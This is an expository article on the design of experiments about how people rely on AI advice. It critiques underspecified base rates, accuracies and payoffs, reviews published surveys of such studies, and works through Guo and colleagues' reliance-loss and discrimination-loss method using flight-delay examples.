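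The same goes for AI advice. Where half of flights leave late, a "delay" prediction is 80% likely to be right. Following it is therefore a good decision even if the flight leaves on time, unless something else on the screen should lower that probability. The usual measures count that decision as a mistake when the flight leaves on time. If another participant wanted to book and ignored the same prediction on a hunch, they count her choice as correct self-reliance, although it had only a 20% chance of being right.

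If researchers pick many trials at random, a participant's average score will be close to the expected score for her decisions. But experiments often show everyone the same few cases. An 80% accurate AI will be wrong on seven or more of twenty random cases about 9% of the time. If that happens, every participant sees the AI do worse than its true accuracy, and recruiting more people won't correct this.

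### Trials that don't match the stated accuracy

In twenty trials, a 95% accurate AI makes one mistake on average, which is too few to study how people respond to mistakes. Researchers often take the easy solution of choosing more cases that the AI gets wrong, as Schemmer and colleagues did with hotel reviews.

In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, 46 participants diagnosed fictional patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever, using two AI tools. The tools were right on about 82% and 73% of test cases, but the researchers sampled 30 correct and 30 incorrect predictions from each. The instructions described colds as the "most prevalent human disease" and dengue as "very rare", with only six locally acquired cases reported in Europe. In the trials, however, the three diseases were evenly represented for one tool, and dengue was over-represented for the other, which the researchers had trained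 on too many dengue cases.

Participants who believed the instructions should hardly ever have diagnosed dengue from such vague symptoms, but matching the answer key required diagnosing it often. The researchers used both standards, treating similar numbers of influenza and cold diagnoses as a sign of base-rate neglect but scoring reliance against the answer key. With the tool that overpredicted dengue, participants switched to correct advice after a wrong first answer only 12% of the time, compared with 55% for the other tool, and the researchers classed 39 of the 46 as relying too little on it. But these participants had just read that dengue is very rare, which gave them a good reason to reject a diagnosis of dengue.

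One experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) used an even more extreme selection. The assistant argued for the correct answer on either all four introductory questions or none. For the final question, the researchers picked the one that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant always argued for a wrong answer. Participants whose assistant had been helpful had no warning that its accuracy would fall from 100% to zero. The design is a reasonable way to study persuasion, but whether a participant was wrong to give in depends on what she could infer from the earlier questions, which were selected differently.

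Some published studies gave participants enough information, but the information was inaccurate. Hullman and colleagues found that the most common reason was that the stated accuracy came from held-out data (cases set aside for testing the model) and differed from the AI's accuracy on the trials.

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, created the mismatch to study it. In their first experiment, 1,994 people predicted the outcomes of 40 speed dates. Some read that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on a large data set, and others got no figure. The researchers had trained four models with those accuracies and picked dates on which all four made the same predictions, so every figure was true and everyone saw the same advice. Participants followed it more when the stated accuracy was 90% or 95%. Halfway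 through, they learned that the model had been right on 80% of the dates so far. After that, the stated figure still had an effect, but a smaller one.

In the third experiment, the stated accuracy was 50% or 90%, and the model was right on 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 dates. Both the stated and the observed accuracy affected how often people followed the model on the next 20. The evidence for these effects is good because Yin and colleagues assigned people to groups at random and showed them all the same predictions for those later dates. It is much harder to say how much the two figures should have affected people's decisions.

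A participant who read "90%" and then learned that the model had been right on 11 of 20 dates should conclude that the stated figure doesn't apply here, because a model that was 90% accurate on dates like these would do that badly only about once in 17,000 tries. Even a sample as small as 20 is therefore enough to cast doubt on the stated figure, although Rechkemmer and Yin, who used a similar design, suggest that people's heavy reliance on observed accuracy may be irrational because it came from so few trials. In both experiments the model was then right on 80% of the remaining dates, which she could not have expected from either figure.

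Researchers can choose cases on which the AI is as accurate as it is overall. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants learned that the AI was accurate 85% of the time, which was true of both the full data set and the images they saw. The instructions also said, correctly, that the AI might do well on images that people find hard and miss some that look easy. Researchers who need more AI errors can run more trials, or they can select a higher share of errors and tell participants how accurate the AI is on the selected cases. The second option ensures that participants face the same decision problem the researchers analyze, though it may make them warier of the AI than they would be in ordinary use.

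### Ways to give participants the information

When participants don't know how the signals relate to the states, researchers have no single Bayesian answer to compare theirs with. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid note this in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on AI advice of unknown reliability. Researchers can supply the missing information in several ways, but each has a weakness.

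The most direct way to inform participants is to state the base rate and the AI's accuracy for each state. This is enough if participants see only the AI's label. In the flight experiment, though, they also see the carrier, the departure time and recent delays, and how all of these relate to delays and to the AI's mistakes can't be explained in a short sentence. Participants also can't calculate a posterior if the rates are described only in vague words such as "common" and "very rare".

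People may also fail to use the numbers, so the format matters. According to *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), participants adjusted their own confidence more appropriately when the AI's confidence appeared as a calibrated frequency ("8 out of 10") than when it appeared as a probability. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) found in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* that familiar analogies could help people understand an AI's stated accuracy, but did not necessarily improve their reliance on it or the team's performance.

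Labeled examples can convey more than a sentence can. Before the trials begin, participants look through past flights, each with its details, the AI's prediction and the outcome. But a sample can be unrepresentative. If one flight in ten leaves late, 20 examples have about a one-in-eight chance of including no late flights. Hullman and colleagues therefore calculate the normative decision from the examples participants saw rather than from the full data set. There can still be disagreement about the right decision, because most combinations of carrier, route and hour will never appear among the examples, and sensible people may generalize from them differently.

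A third method is to show participants the posterior, such as "31% chance of delay". They then don't need the base rate, and Hullman and colleagues warn that adding it may confuse them. Someone who also reads that only one flight in ten is late might lower the 31%, though it already reflects the base rate. With this method, participants only have to compare a number with a threshold, so the experiment reveals little about how people judge whether an AI is right.

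The displayed number may also not be enough for participants who have their own information, including the domain knowledge that some researchers rely on to fill gaps in the instructions. A traveller who knows that an airport floods in autumn can't tell whether the 40% already accounts for flooding, so she doesn't know whether raising her estimate would correct it or count the flooding twice. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) proves that in some cases a rational person with private information can't find the best way to combine it with the AI's confidence, even if that confidence is perfectly calibrated.

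Finally, researchers can reveal the outcome after every trial, but participants learn slowly this way. With one flight in ten late, the 80% accurate AI predicts "delay" about five times in 20 trials. The true chance of delay after such a prediction is 31%, but there is about a 17% chance that at least three of the five flights will leave late. A participant who sees that happen could reasonably, but mistakenly, decide to follow "delay" predictions from then on. Feedback also changes the standard for a good decision during the experiment, because the best decision on the twentieth trial takes into account nineteen outcomes that were unknown on the first. Hullman and colleagues point out that researchers who want participants to have stable beliefs will need many trials if feedback is the only source of information.

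### Groups that receive different information

Most reliance experiments compare groups, for instance one that sees only the AI's prediction and another that sees extra detail. If the detail is informative, the two groups have different best achievable scores.

Suppose again that one flight in ten leaves late and that both kinds of error carry the same penalty. The first group sees only the label, which is "delay" for 26 of every 100 flights. Only 8 of those 26 leave late, so the best policy is to book everything, which is right 90% of the time. The second group's screen divides the 26 into 6 flights marked "delay very likely", 5 of which leave late, and 20 marked "delay possible", 3 of which do. Participants who know these rates should turn down the 6 and book the rest, which is right 94% of the time.

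If the first group scores 89% and the second scores 90%, the second display led to more right answers. This doesn't show that it helped people use the AI's advice more sensibly, because the first group came within one percentage point of the best it could do, while the second fell four points short.

Feedback can create the same imbalance. In a blog post about the survey of published studies, Jessica Hullman mentions experiments in which only some groups learned the outcome after each decision. Those groups could gradually work out the base rate and the AI's accuracy, so they had an easier problem.

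The used-car experiment described earlier raises a subtler problem. Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict on a price, while others also saw its two separate assessments, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications. Mishra and colleagues chose the listings so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. Participants who could see that the assessments agreed followed the verdict more often, and the researchers concluded that people treat agreement as proof.

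Outside this experiment, agreement between assessments is usually evidence that they are right. If two independent assessments are each right 75% of the time on a yes-or-no question, they are right 90% of the time when they agree. A participant who relied on agreement in this way would follow the AI more when its parts agreed, as these participants did. It would be fair to call this a mistake only if they knew that agreement did not make the AI more likely to be right about these listings. One remedy that Mishra and colleagues propose is to state what disagreement implies about the system's reliability.

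## How often published studies leave the problem unspecified

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) surveyed 46 published studies to estimate how common the gaps criticized so far are. Their paper, *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, is the conference version of the 2024 work that supplied the flight example.

### The survey of 46 studies

Hullman and colleagues picked the studies at random from Lai and colleagues' overview of the field. They give the period as 2018 to 2021, but their full list, in an appendix to the 2024 version, includes one study each from 2013, 2015 and 2017. Leaving out those three would barely change the results.

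Two of the three authors did the coding. Each read about half of the studies alone and then discussed the difficult ones with the other, so for most studies the verdict depends on one reader. They asked five questions:

- Does the task have a true answer?
- Do the researchers draw conclusions about flaws in people's decisions?
- Did participants have enough information for an ideal decision-maker to find the best response?
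- Did the researchers analyze decisions by the same scoring rule they used to pay for them?
- Was the pay flat, meaning the same whatever participants answered?

Seven studies were excluded at the first question, most because they dealt with things like perceived fairness or taste in music. The other 39 all drew conclusions about flawed decisions, for instance that people relied too much on the AI. For those 39, the answers to the remaining questions were as follows.

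| Question | Yes | In some conditions or experiments | No | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information to find the best decision? | 7 | 3 | 25 | 4 |
| Same rule for paying and analyzing? | 7 | 1 | 25 | 6 |
| Flat pay? | 14 | 1 | 16 | 7 |

The last row adds up to 38. The appendix shows that the missing study is a 2019 study of tools for medical decision-making, and that the coders marked it "NA" on pay.

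Hullman and colleagues conclude that "at best, over 70%" of the studies gave participants no chance to do well by the researchers' own standard. That figure seems to count the four unclear studies as failures, giving 29 of 39, or 74%. If all four gave participants enough information, the share is 25 of 39, or 64%.

The results also depend on some close judgments. In *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making*, a blog post about an earlier draft, Jessica Hullman (2024) reported that the coders had set aside 11 studies rather than seven, and that six of the remaining 35 (17%) gave participants enough information. In the published version, 18% did so in every condition, so the recoding made little difference.

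The coders leniently counted a flat fee as a clear scoring rule because it gives every answer the same score, even though this means no answer is better than any other. Two of the ten studies that passed in full or in part paid flat fees. If passing required a rule that pays more for some answers than for others, eight of the 39 studies would pass at least in part.

Ten of the 25 failing studies paid flat fees, which automatically met the requirement for a clear scoring rule, so they must have failed for some other reason. Most likely, their participants didn't know the base rate or how reliable the AI was. Paying for performance didn't guarantee a well-defined problem either. Of the 16 studies that the coders were sure did not pay a flat fee, only six gave all participants enough information.

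According to the appendix, only four of the 39 studies gave enough information in every condition and used the same rule to pay participants and to analyze their decisions. One of the four should not have counted because it paid a flat fee, and Hullman and colleagues themselves point out that researchers who pay a flat fee have to analyze decisions by a different rule. The other three are a 2020 study of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a model, and two 2019 studies of human-AI teams by Bansal and colleagues.

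Participants in the other studies may well have relied on the AI too much, as those studies concluded. But we can't tell from the published results whether they did or were making sensible guesses about what the instructions left out.

### What researchers report about pay

*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) looked at pay alone, in 97 papers published up to November 2023. All of them recruited crowd workers, people who do short paid tasks online. The review started from a list of 81 studies from the same overview by Lai and colleagues, so its sample overlaps with the one above and the two reviews are not independent evidence.

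Kaur and colleagues report that 88 papers describe pay: 47 with both base pay and a bonus, 41 with base pay only and five with a bonus only. Those counts add up to 93, not 88. Kaur and colleagues also report that 83 papers mention base pay, and if 47 of those mention a bonus too, 36 mention base pay only. The 41 is probably the number of papers that mention just one of the two (36 + 5).

| Pay described in the paper | Papers |
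|---|---|
| Base pay and bonus | 47 |
| Base pay only | 36 |
| Bonus only | 5 |
| No mention of incentives | 8 |
| Unaccounted for | 1 |
| Total | 97 |

Fifty-two papers, a little over half, mention a bonus. Some of those bonuses didn't depend on making good decisions, such as 25 cents for completing a survey. Kaur and colleagues also have a category for bonuses that involve luck, including a scheme that picked one prediction at random and paid $1 if it was right. But that scheme rewards accuracy, since a participant who doesn't know which prediction will count has a reason to get all of them right.

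When bonuses did depend on performance, they were usually based on accuracy, which penalizes both kinds of error equally, but the payment schemes varied widely. One study paid 5 cents for each correct prediction and deducted 2 cents for each wrong one. Another paid $1 for taking part and a $5 bonus for accuracy above 65%. In an experiment with 20 trials and an AI that is right 85% of the time, a participant who accepted every answer would have about a 98% chance of earning that bonus. She would have little reason to look for the AI's mistakes, so it would be odd to blame her for missing them.

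Researchers seldom explained how they chose the amounts. A few cited the minimum wage or the recruitment platform's recommendations, and a few ran pilot studies to estimate how long the task would take. Kaur and colleagues report that researchers mostly set base pay by rule of thumb, and they give the figure 83 of 97 for this finding, but 83 is the number of papers that mention base pay at all. They do not separately count unexplained amounts.

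For judging reliance, whether participants understood the payment rule matters more than what they were paid, but only five of the 97 papers discuss how the researchers communicated the rule. In one, a comprehension test included a question about the rewards. In another, participants read that at least the top half of them would receive $2 for thorough work, but the researchers had planned to pay everyone. A reader who knew only that everyone received the $2 would misunderstand the problem participants thought they were solving.

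### Newer studies and chatbots

Both reviews stop before most of the research on chatbots, and the evidence on later practice is less complete. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, mostly from 2023 to 2025, and recorded the measures, tasks, participants and type of AI in each. They didn't record the payoffs or base rates, so their review can't show whether specification has improved. They also found that researchers still judge reliance mainly by whether the AI was right.

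*AI Knows Best?* (2025), which studied tutoring decisions, and *Adjust for Trust* (2025), which compared a calibrated AI with an overconfident one, both define overreliance as following advice that turned out to be wrong. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 320 participants received $5 for taking part. The AI's accuracy over the 20 test trials varied substantially between participants, so two people who followed it equally often could have received advice of quite different accuracy.

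Some recent studies reward accuracy, including *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), according to its full title. Participants in its experiments could decline to answer, but a reward for right answers doesn't by itself determine when they should. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, guessing is never worse than declining. If declining earns nothing but a wrong answer loses as much as a right one earns, participants should decline whenever they are less than 50% sure. Researchers need to have told participants the payoff for a wrong answer before they can conclude that participants decline too rarely.

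Chatbots add a difficulty because their answers are often long and take work to check. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes overreliance as relying on AI without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. How much checking is adequate depends on how long it takes and how much harm an error would do. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) argues that outcome-based measures can't separate rational reliance from blind compliance.

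The cost of effort can matter even when the rest of the problem is complete. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a participant who either accepts the AI's answer or works out her own. Let P_AI and P_H be the chances that the AI and the participant would be right, γ the reward for a right answer, β the penalty for a wrong one, and λ the cost to her of the effort. If she accepts, she expects P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β. If she works it out, she expects P_H × γ − (1 − P_H) × β − λ. Accepting is at least as good when

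P_AI ≥ P_H − λ ÷ (γ + β).

In the standard version of Holstein and colleagues' experiment, a right answer earned 6 pence. Suppose there is no penalty for a wrong answer and a participant values the effort of working through a case at 0.6 pence. She should then accept the AI's answer even if it is up to 10 percentage points less likely to be right than her own. Holstein and colleagues call this overreliance and attribute it to the incentives, since the participant in their model is rational and fully informed. She does give up some accuracy, but her choice is a mistake only by a standard that ignores her effort, and few people doing paid tasks online would accept that standard.

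### Other reasons for doubt

Jason Collins, who is outside this group of researchers and works on using AI to improve financial decisions, compares the field to psychology before its replication crisis in *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research* (2025). He complains of weak theory, small samples and analyses that researchers didn't commit to in advance. Fewer than 10% of the papers he read had openly available data. When he wrote to researchers for their data and materials, about 20% sent them within a day, but most never replied.

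These are one reader's impressions rather than a systematic survey, and Collins does not discuss payoffs. His complaint about missing materials is still relevant, because outsiders need to see what participants read to check whether the problem was well defined. An experiment could also specify every payoff and probability and still be too small to trust.

*The AI behind the curtain*, a later post by Collins (2026) about deception, gives as one example a 2022 experiment by Rastogi and colleagues on anchoring, the tendency to stick too closely to the first answer one sees. The researchers told participants that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice trials on which that was true. Its accuracy on the test set was 66.5%, and the researchers reversed some of its predictions in the main task, so the advice participants saw was right only 58.3% of the time.

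Rastogi and colleagues defend the gap as realistic, because an AI can do worse on new cases than on the ones its developers tested. That does happen, and people then trust the AI when they shouldn't. Collins replies that the experiment gave participants good reason to trust the AI, so it can't isolate a bias. His objection seems right at least for the early trials, before participants could have noticed that the AI was doing badly.

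### Objections to requiring a full specification

Some researchers deliberately leave out parts of the problem because they expect participants to fill them in from experience. A frequent flyer, for example, already has some idea of how often flights are late. Hullman and colleagues respond that the researchers are then also grading her on whether her experience matches their data. If she mostly flies in winter and the data come from summer, she could score badly even if she reads every screen correctly.

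They suggest asking the participant for her own prediction first and treating it as part of the signal. The researcher can then work out how often flights leave late when the participant expects a delay and the AI doesn't. This works well when participants are experts, but in most experiments they aren't. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed used lay people or crowd workers, and that 45% used tasks unrelated to participants' expertise.

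Vague instructions don't bring real motives into the laboratory, as noted earlier, so they don't address the worry that real-life goals are too personal for a researcher to assign. Someone voting in an imaginary election, for example, isn't acting out of civic duty, whatever the instructions leave out.

A commenter on Hullman's blog post raised a harder case, from research they had done on hospital patients whose condition suddenly worsens. The possible responses range from hanging a bag of fluids to calling an emergency team, and no short list of actions covers them. The true state is also hard to establish, because patients who respond to treatment never suffer the event that the model predicted.

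This is a convincing reason to think that some decisions can't be fully specified, at least with current methods. But it is an equally good reason to doubt verdicts about reliance in those settings, because we can't say that a doctor who followed the model relied on it too much unless we know which response was best for the patient.

Others object that people don't reason by Bayes' rule, but the rule is a standard for judging behaviour, not a prediction of it. Hullman and colleagues add that researchers may reject it if they defend their alternative with the same rigour. The choice of standard can change which decisions count as correct. Suppose the AI is right about 80% of late flights and 80% of on-time ones, the two errors are equally bad, and participants don't know the base rate. Someone who wants to keep her worst-case error rate as low as possible should always follow the AI, because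 she will then be wrong 20% of the time on average whatever the base rate is. If she books every flight, she could be wrong every time.

Suppose that one flight in ten is late. A Bayesian who knew this would book every flight and be wrong only 10% of the time. By that standard the cautious participant relies on the AI too much, even though she is doing the right thing by her own. A researcher who gives up Bayes' rule therefore still has to name a standard, and the cautious participant would still need to know the payoff for each error.

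The earlier criticism that a single clear target suppresses variety in people's values draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of "value collapse." The criticism is stronger after an experiment ends, because if designers choose the display that scores best under one set of payoffs, people with other priorities may have to use a display that suits them badly. But vague instructions wouldn't prevent that, because the designers would still rank the displays by some score, usually accuracy.

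Finally, a task with stated probabilities and payments is artificial, and it is reasonable to worry about that, since few travellers ever see a table of payoffs. But crowd workers judging imaginary flights for a fee are already in an artificial situation. Kaur and colleagues note that money may become their main motive, whatever the stakes in the story. Hullman and colleagues describe any step from the laboratory to the world as "a leap of faith" and argue that researchers should at least understand the situation they are leaping from. A full specification can show what participants were responding to, even though it can't make the experiment realistic.

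### What an underspecified study can still show

Hullman and colleagues do not dismiss every study that fails their test. If researchers give AI advice to a randomly chosen half of their participants and that half gets more answers right, the advice caused the improvement, even if nobody knew the base rate or the payoffs. But the researchers can't conclude that the other half made bad decisions, because those participants never received the information used to grade them.

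Even a sound estimate of this kind applies only to cases like the ones in the experiment. Suppose participants working alone answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. With advice, they switch on half of all disagreements, whether or not the AI is right. If the AI is right on 80% of the trials, their accuracy rises to 70%. If the researchers pick trials so that the AI is right on only half, accuracy falls to 55%. Participants behave the same way in both experiments, but AI advice appears to help in the first and harm in the second.

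Researchers can also report behaviour without judging it. They can show, for example, that explanations made people switch more often, or that people with explanations accepted more wrong advice. To claim that explanations cause overreliance requires a standard for judging behaviour, because people who accept more wrong advice may also accept more right advice and earn more overall. Purely descriptive studies avoid this problem. They might describe the difficulties child-welfare screeners have with a model's predictions, or the things people care about when they use one.

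Researchers can arguably detect one kind of mistake without knowing anyone's payoffs. Suppose they randomly assign people to read either "20% chance of delay" or "80% chance of leaving on time" about the same flight. If 70% of the first group book it and 85% of the second do, the wording must have changed some people's decisions. Assuming that people took the two phrases to mean the same thing, and that those whose choices changed weren't indifferent between booking and not booking, the wording led some of them to choose badly. But without the payoffs, the researchers can't tell whether the first group booked too rarely or the second too often.

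## Computing the best attainable score and locating the losses

Once a study specifies the payoffs and the probabilities, researchers can calculate the best score anyone could have expected and how far participants fell short of it. Guo and colleagues set out a method for this in their 2024 paper criticizing the usual definition of appropriate reliance. They divide the shortfall into the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely and the loss from following it in the wrong cases.

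### Scores and losses

In this method, the participant has two recommendations in front of her, her own first answer and the AI's, and submits one of them. When they agree there is nothing to choose, so the reliance level covers only disagreements:

reliance level = P(final answer = AI's answer, given that AI's answer ≠ first answer).

Let S_AI be the score that the AI's answer earns on a trial, S_H the score that the participant's first answer earns, and v everything she can see, including both answers. The method compares four expected scores.

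| Score | Who would earn it | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, R₀ | Someone who always submits the answer of whichever party is better on average | max(E[S_AI], E[S_H]) |
| Benchmark, R | An ideal user who picks the better bet on every trial | E[max(E[S_AI given v], E[S_H given v])] |
| Best score at her level, Rₘ | An ideal user who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the participant did | As for R, with the reliance level fixed |
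| Actual score, B | The participant | E[S(final answer, θ)] |

To find Rₘ, a researcher ranks the disagreements by how much more the AI's answer can be expected to earn than the first answer. The ideal user follows the AI from the top of the list down and stops on reaching the participant's reliance level. Guo and colleagues then define two losses:

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) ÷ (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) ÷ (R − R₀)

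Reliance loss comes from following the AI at the wrong rate. Discrimination loss comes from failing to distinguish cases where following the AI is the better choice from cases where it isn't. Both are fractions of R − R₀, the most anyone could gain by choosing case by case. A participant overrelies if her reliance level is above the ideal user's and underrelies if it is below, so she can't do both at once, although she could under the usual measures.

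The method requires a choice between two distinct recommendations. It is poorly suited to numerical answers, such as prices, because people often settle on a figure between their own and the AI's.

### One hundred disagreements

Suppose a participant predicts whether flights will leave late, earns one point for each right answer, and disagrees with the AI about 100 flights. The AI is right on 80% of the 50 domestic flights and 40% of the 50 international ones. The screen shows which kind each flight is, and she has seen enough past examples to know both rates. Since the question has only two answers, her first answer on these flights is right whenever the AI is wrong.

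Someone who always follows the AI gets 40 domestic and 20 international flights right, or 0.60 points per flight. Someone who never follows it gets 0.40, so the baseline is the higher score, 0.60. An ideal user follows the AI on domestic flights and keeps her own answer on international ones. She gets 40 domestic and 30 international flights right, so the benchmark is 0.70, at a reliance level of 50%.

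The participant follows the AI on 70% of each kind of flight. She is correct on 62% of the domestic flights and 46% of the international ones, for an average score of 0.54. She could have scored 0.66 with the same number of acceptances by following the AI on all 50 domestic flights and only 20 international ones.

| | Follows AI, domestic | Follows AI, international | Reliance level | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
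| Always follows (baseline) | 50 | 50 | 100% | 0.60 |
| Ideal user (benchmark) | 50 | 0 | 50% | 0.70 |
| Best at a 70% level | 50 | 20 | 70% | 0.66 |
| Participant | 35 | 35 | 70% | 0.54 |

She lost 0.04 points per flight by relying on the AI too often or too rarely, and 0.12 by choosing the wrong flights to rely on it for. Dividing each by the 0.10 points that an ideal user gains over the baseline gives a reliance loss of 0.4 and a discrimination loss of 1.2. They add up to more than 1 because she scored below the baseline.

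By this definition she overrelies on the AI, but telling her to follow it less would be bad advice. If she treats both kinds of flight alike, her score is 0.40 plus 0.20 times her reliance level. Cutting back to the "appropriate" 50% would lower it to 0.50, and following the AI every time would raise it to 0.60. Relying less would raise her score only if she cut back on the international flights. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that steps to reduce one of the losses will probably affect the other.

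Even the ideal user makes 30 mistakes, accepting 10 wrong recommendations on domestic flights and rejecting 20 right ones on international flights. By the usual measures, her overreliance rate on these disagreements is 25% and her underreliance rate is 33%. Her RAIR is 67% and her RSR is 75%, so a participant should be compared with those figures rather than with 100%. The participant's RAIR is higher, at 70%, but her RSR is only 30%.

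### The same behaviour with other payoffs

Now suppose the AI predicts "delay" in all 100 disagreements, and a correct "delay" earns three points while a correct "no delay" still earns one. The threshold for answering "delay" falls to 25%. International flights on which the AI predicts a delay leave late 40% of the time, so following the AI is now the better choice for them too, earning 1.2 points on average against 0.6 for "no delay".

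The best policy is to follow the AI every time, which earns 1.80 points per flight. The participant's behaviour hasn't changed, but her reliance level of 70% is now too low, and she scores 1.38. The best score at that level is 1.62, which she would get by keeping her own answer only on international flights. She therefore loses 0.18 points per flight by relying on the AI too little and 0.24 by keeping her own answer on the wrong flights.

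These losses can't be expressed as fractions of R − R₀, which is zero because always following the AI is both the baseline and the benchmark. Nobody could gain by choosing case by case, but the participant still gave up 0.42 points per flight, and a researcher can report that loss in points.

The fractions also mislead when the baseline and benchmark are nearly equal. If a right answer again earns one point, and the AI is right about 49% of the international flights instead of 40%, the baseline is 0.645 and the benchmark is 0.655. The participant, who still follows the AI on 70% of each kind of flight, scores 0.558, while the best score at her level of reliance is 0.651. Her discrimination loss falls from 0.12 to 0.093 points but rises from 1.2 to 9.3 as a fraction. Studies should report the loss in points as well as the fraction.

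Measuring losses in points also keeps researchers from overstating misuse. If the AI and the participant are equally bad at a task, she earns the same at every reliance level. A researcher who measured only the distance between her reliance level and the ideal one could report severe misuse even though she lost no points.

### Three experiments reanalyzed

Guo and colleagues applied the method to three well-known experiments, and the verdict shifted in a different way each time.

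In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), crowd workers each judged whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. They earned 5 cents a review plus a 40% bonus for each right answer. The AI classified 87% of the test reviews correctly. Some groups saw nothing from the AI, some saw only highlighted words or similar examples, and others saw the AI's prediction with various additions. Lai and Tan concluded that showing the prediction greatly improved performance, and that stating the AI's accuracy improved it further. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which compares such experiments, lists accuracy for this experiment as 51.1% for people alone and 74.6% for people with the AI.

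The improvement is real, but every group scored below the baseline, which here is following the AI every time. Participants followed the AI too rarely, and even an ideal user held to their reliance levels would have scored less than the AI alone. The benchmark was only slightly above the baseline because people's own judgments added almost nothing to the AI's, so no display could have raised participants' scores much above the baseline. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying whether people and AI can do better together.

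Guo and colleagues also used the method to compare two displays. Workers who saw the AI's accuracy had about the same reliance loss as workers who saw a heatmap of important words, but a smaller discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that the accuracy figure helped people tell when the AI's answer was more reliable than their own. It is hard to see how, since the same 87% appeared beside every review. The estimate is also less direct than in the flight example because these workers gave no first answer, so the human recommendation had to be inferred from how people in general judge each review.

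Bansal and colleagues wanted to avoid an AI that was far better than its users, so they selected cases on which its accuracy was close to people's. Their 1,626 participants judged the tone of beer and book reviews or answered logic questions from the law school admission test. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone in every condition. Adding explanations did not significantly improve on showing the AI's confidence. The explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, which the researchers described as overreliance.

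Guo and colleagues reanalyzed the law school questions and confirmed that participants beat the baseline and that explanations made no significant difference. They also found that participants had captured only a small part of the possible gain. Participants followed the AI more often than an ideal user would, but this lowered their scores very little. Nearly all of the shortfall was discrimination loss, so the original diagnosis was right that people relied on the AI too much but misleading about how much this mattered. A designer who accepted that diagnosis might try to lower people's trust in the AI, whereas the reanalysis suggests helping them recognize the questions the AI gets wrong.

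The last experiment comes from *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, 2021). Participants read a defendant's profile, estimated the probability of rearrest and gave a yes-or-no prediction. One group saw the AI's assessment with the profile, and the other saw it after making their own assessment. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference between the groups in accuracy or in either type of error.

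However, the baseline and the benchmark differed between the groups. The baseline was slightly higher for people who saw the AI's assessment straight away, so the same score put them further below what they could have achieved. People who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought their overall use of the AI closer to the right level without helping them see when it was wrong.

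Guo and colleagues also conclude that people did better when they gave probabilities than when they answered yes or no, but part of that advantage comes from the scoring. They scored both kinds of answer as 1 minus the squared error, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Someone who correctly believes that rearrest has a 40% chance therefore expects 0.76 for reporting "40%" but only 0.60 for answering "no". Their comparison with unaided people is more informative. Participants with the AI outscored unaided people on the probability task but not on the yes-or-no task.

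### Estimating the benchmark

The rates were given in the flight example, but in a real experiment researchers have to estimate them from the data. Guo and colleagues imagine 200 participants who each judge 20 defendants, which gives 4,000 observations. To get the baseline, a researcher scores all 4,000 as if everyone had followed the AI, then as if everyone had kept their first answer, and takes the higher average.

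The benchmark is harder to compute because it depends on how likely each party is to be right for every screen a participant might see. If screens differ only in whether a flight is domestic or international, the researcher can count how often each party was right for each type. But a particular review or profile may appear only once, leaving a single outcome in the data. A program that finds the best choice for each screen will then pick whichever answer turned out to be right, so the benchmark will rely on information that participants didn't have.

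This is overfitting, and it can be severe. If each of the 100 flights had a unique description, the calculation would put the benchmark at 1.00 instead of 0.70, since one of the two parties is always right. It would put the ideal reliance level at 60%, because the AI is right about 60 of the flights. The participant's loss from choosing the wrong flights would appear to be 0.36 points instead of 0.12.

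Repeating each screen a few times doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each screen appears in five trials, and the AI and the participant are equally likely to be right, so the screen gives no information about whom to follow. The choice that does better in hindsight will be right in 69% of the trials on average, although no real user could expect to be right in more than 50%.

Guo and colleagues use the overfitted figure as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they group similar screens and calculate the best choice for each group. This gives a lower bound because an ideal user who knows only the group can't do better than one who sees everything. Using too many groups brings back the overfitting, while using too few loses useful distinctions. For instance, combining domestic and international flights would put the benchmark at 0.60. They therefore choose the number of groups by checking how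 well the resulting rule scores on trials they set aside, and they repeat the calculations on resampled data to see how much the estimates vary.

Guo and colleagues' main results use the upper bound, which overfitting can inflate. Their finding that there was little to gain in the hotel-review experiment holds anyway, because even an inflated benchmark was barely above the baseline. Their finding of large unused gains on the law school questions is less certain, because overfitting exaggerates both the gains and the discrimination loss. Support for that finding has to come from the lower bound, which also showed considerable room for improvement and only a modest reliance loss.

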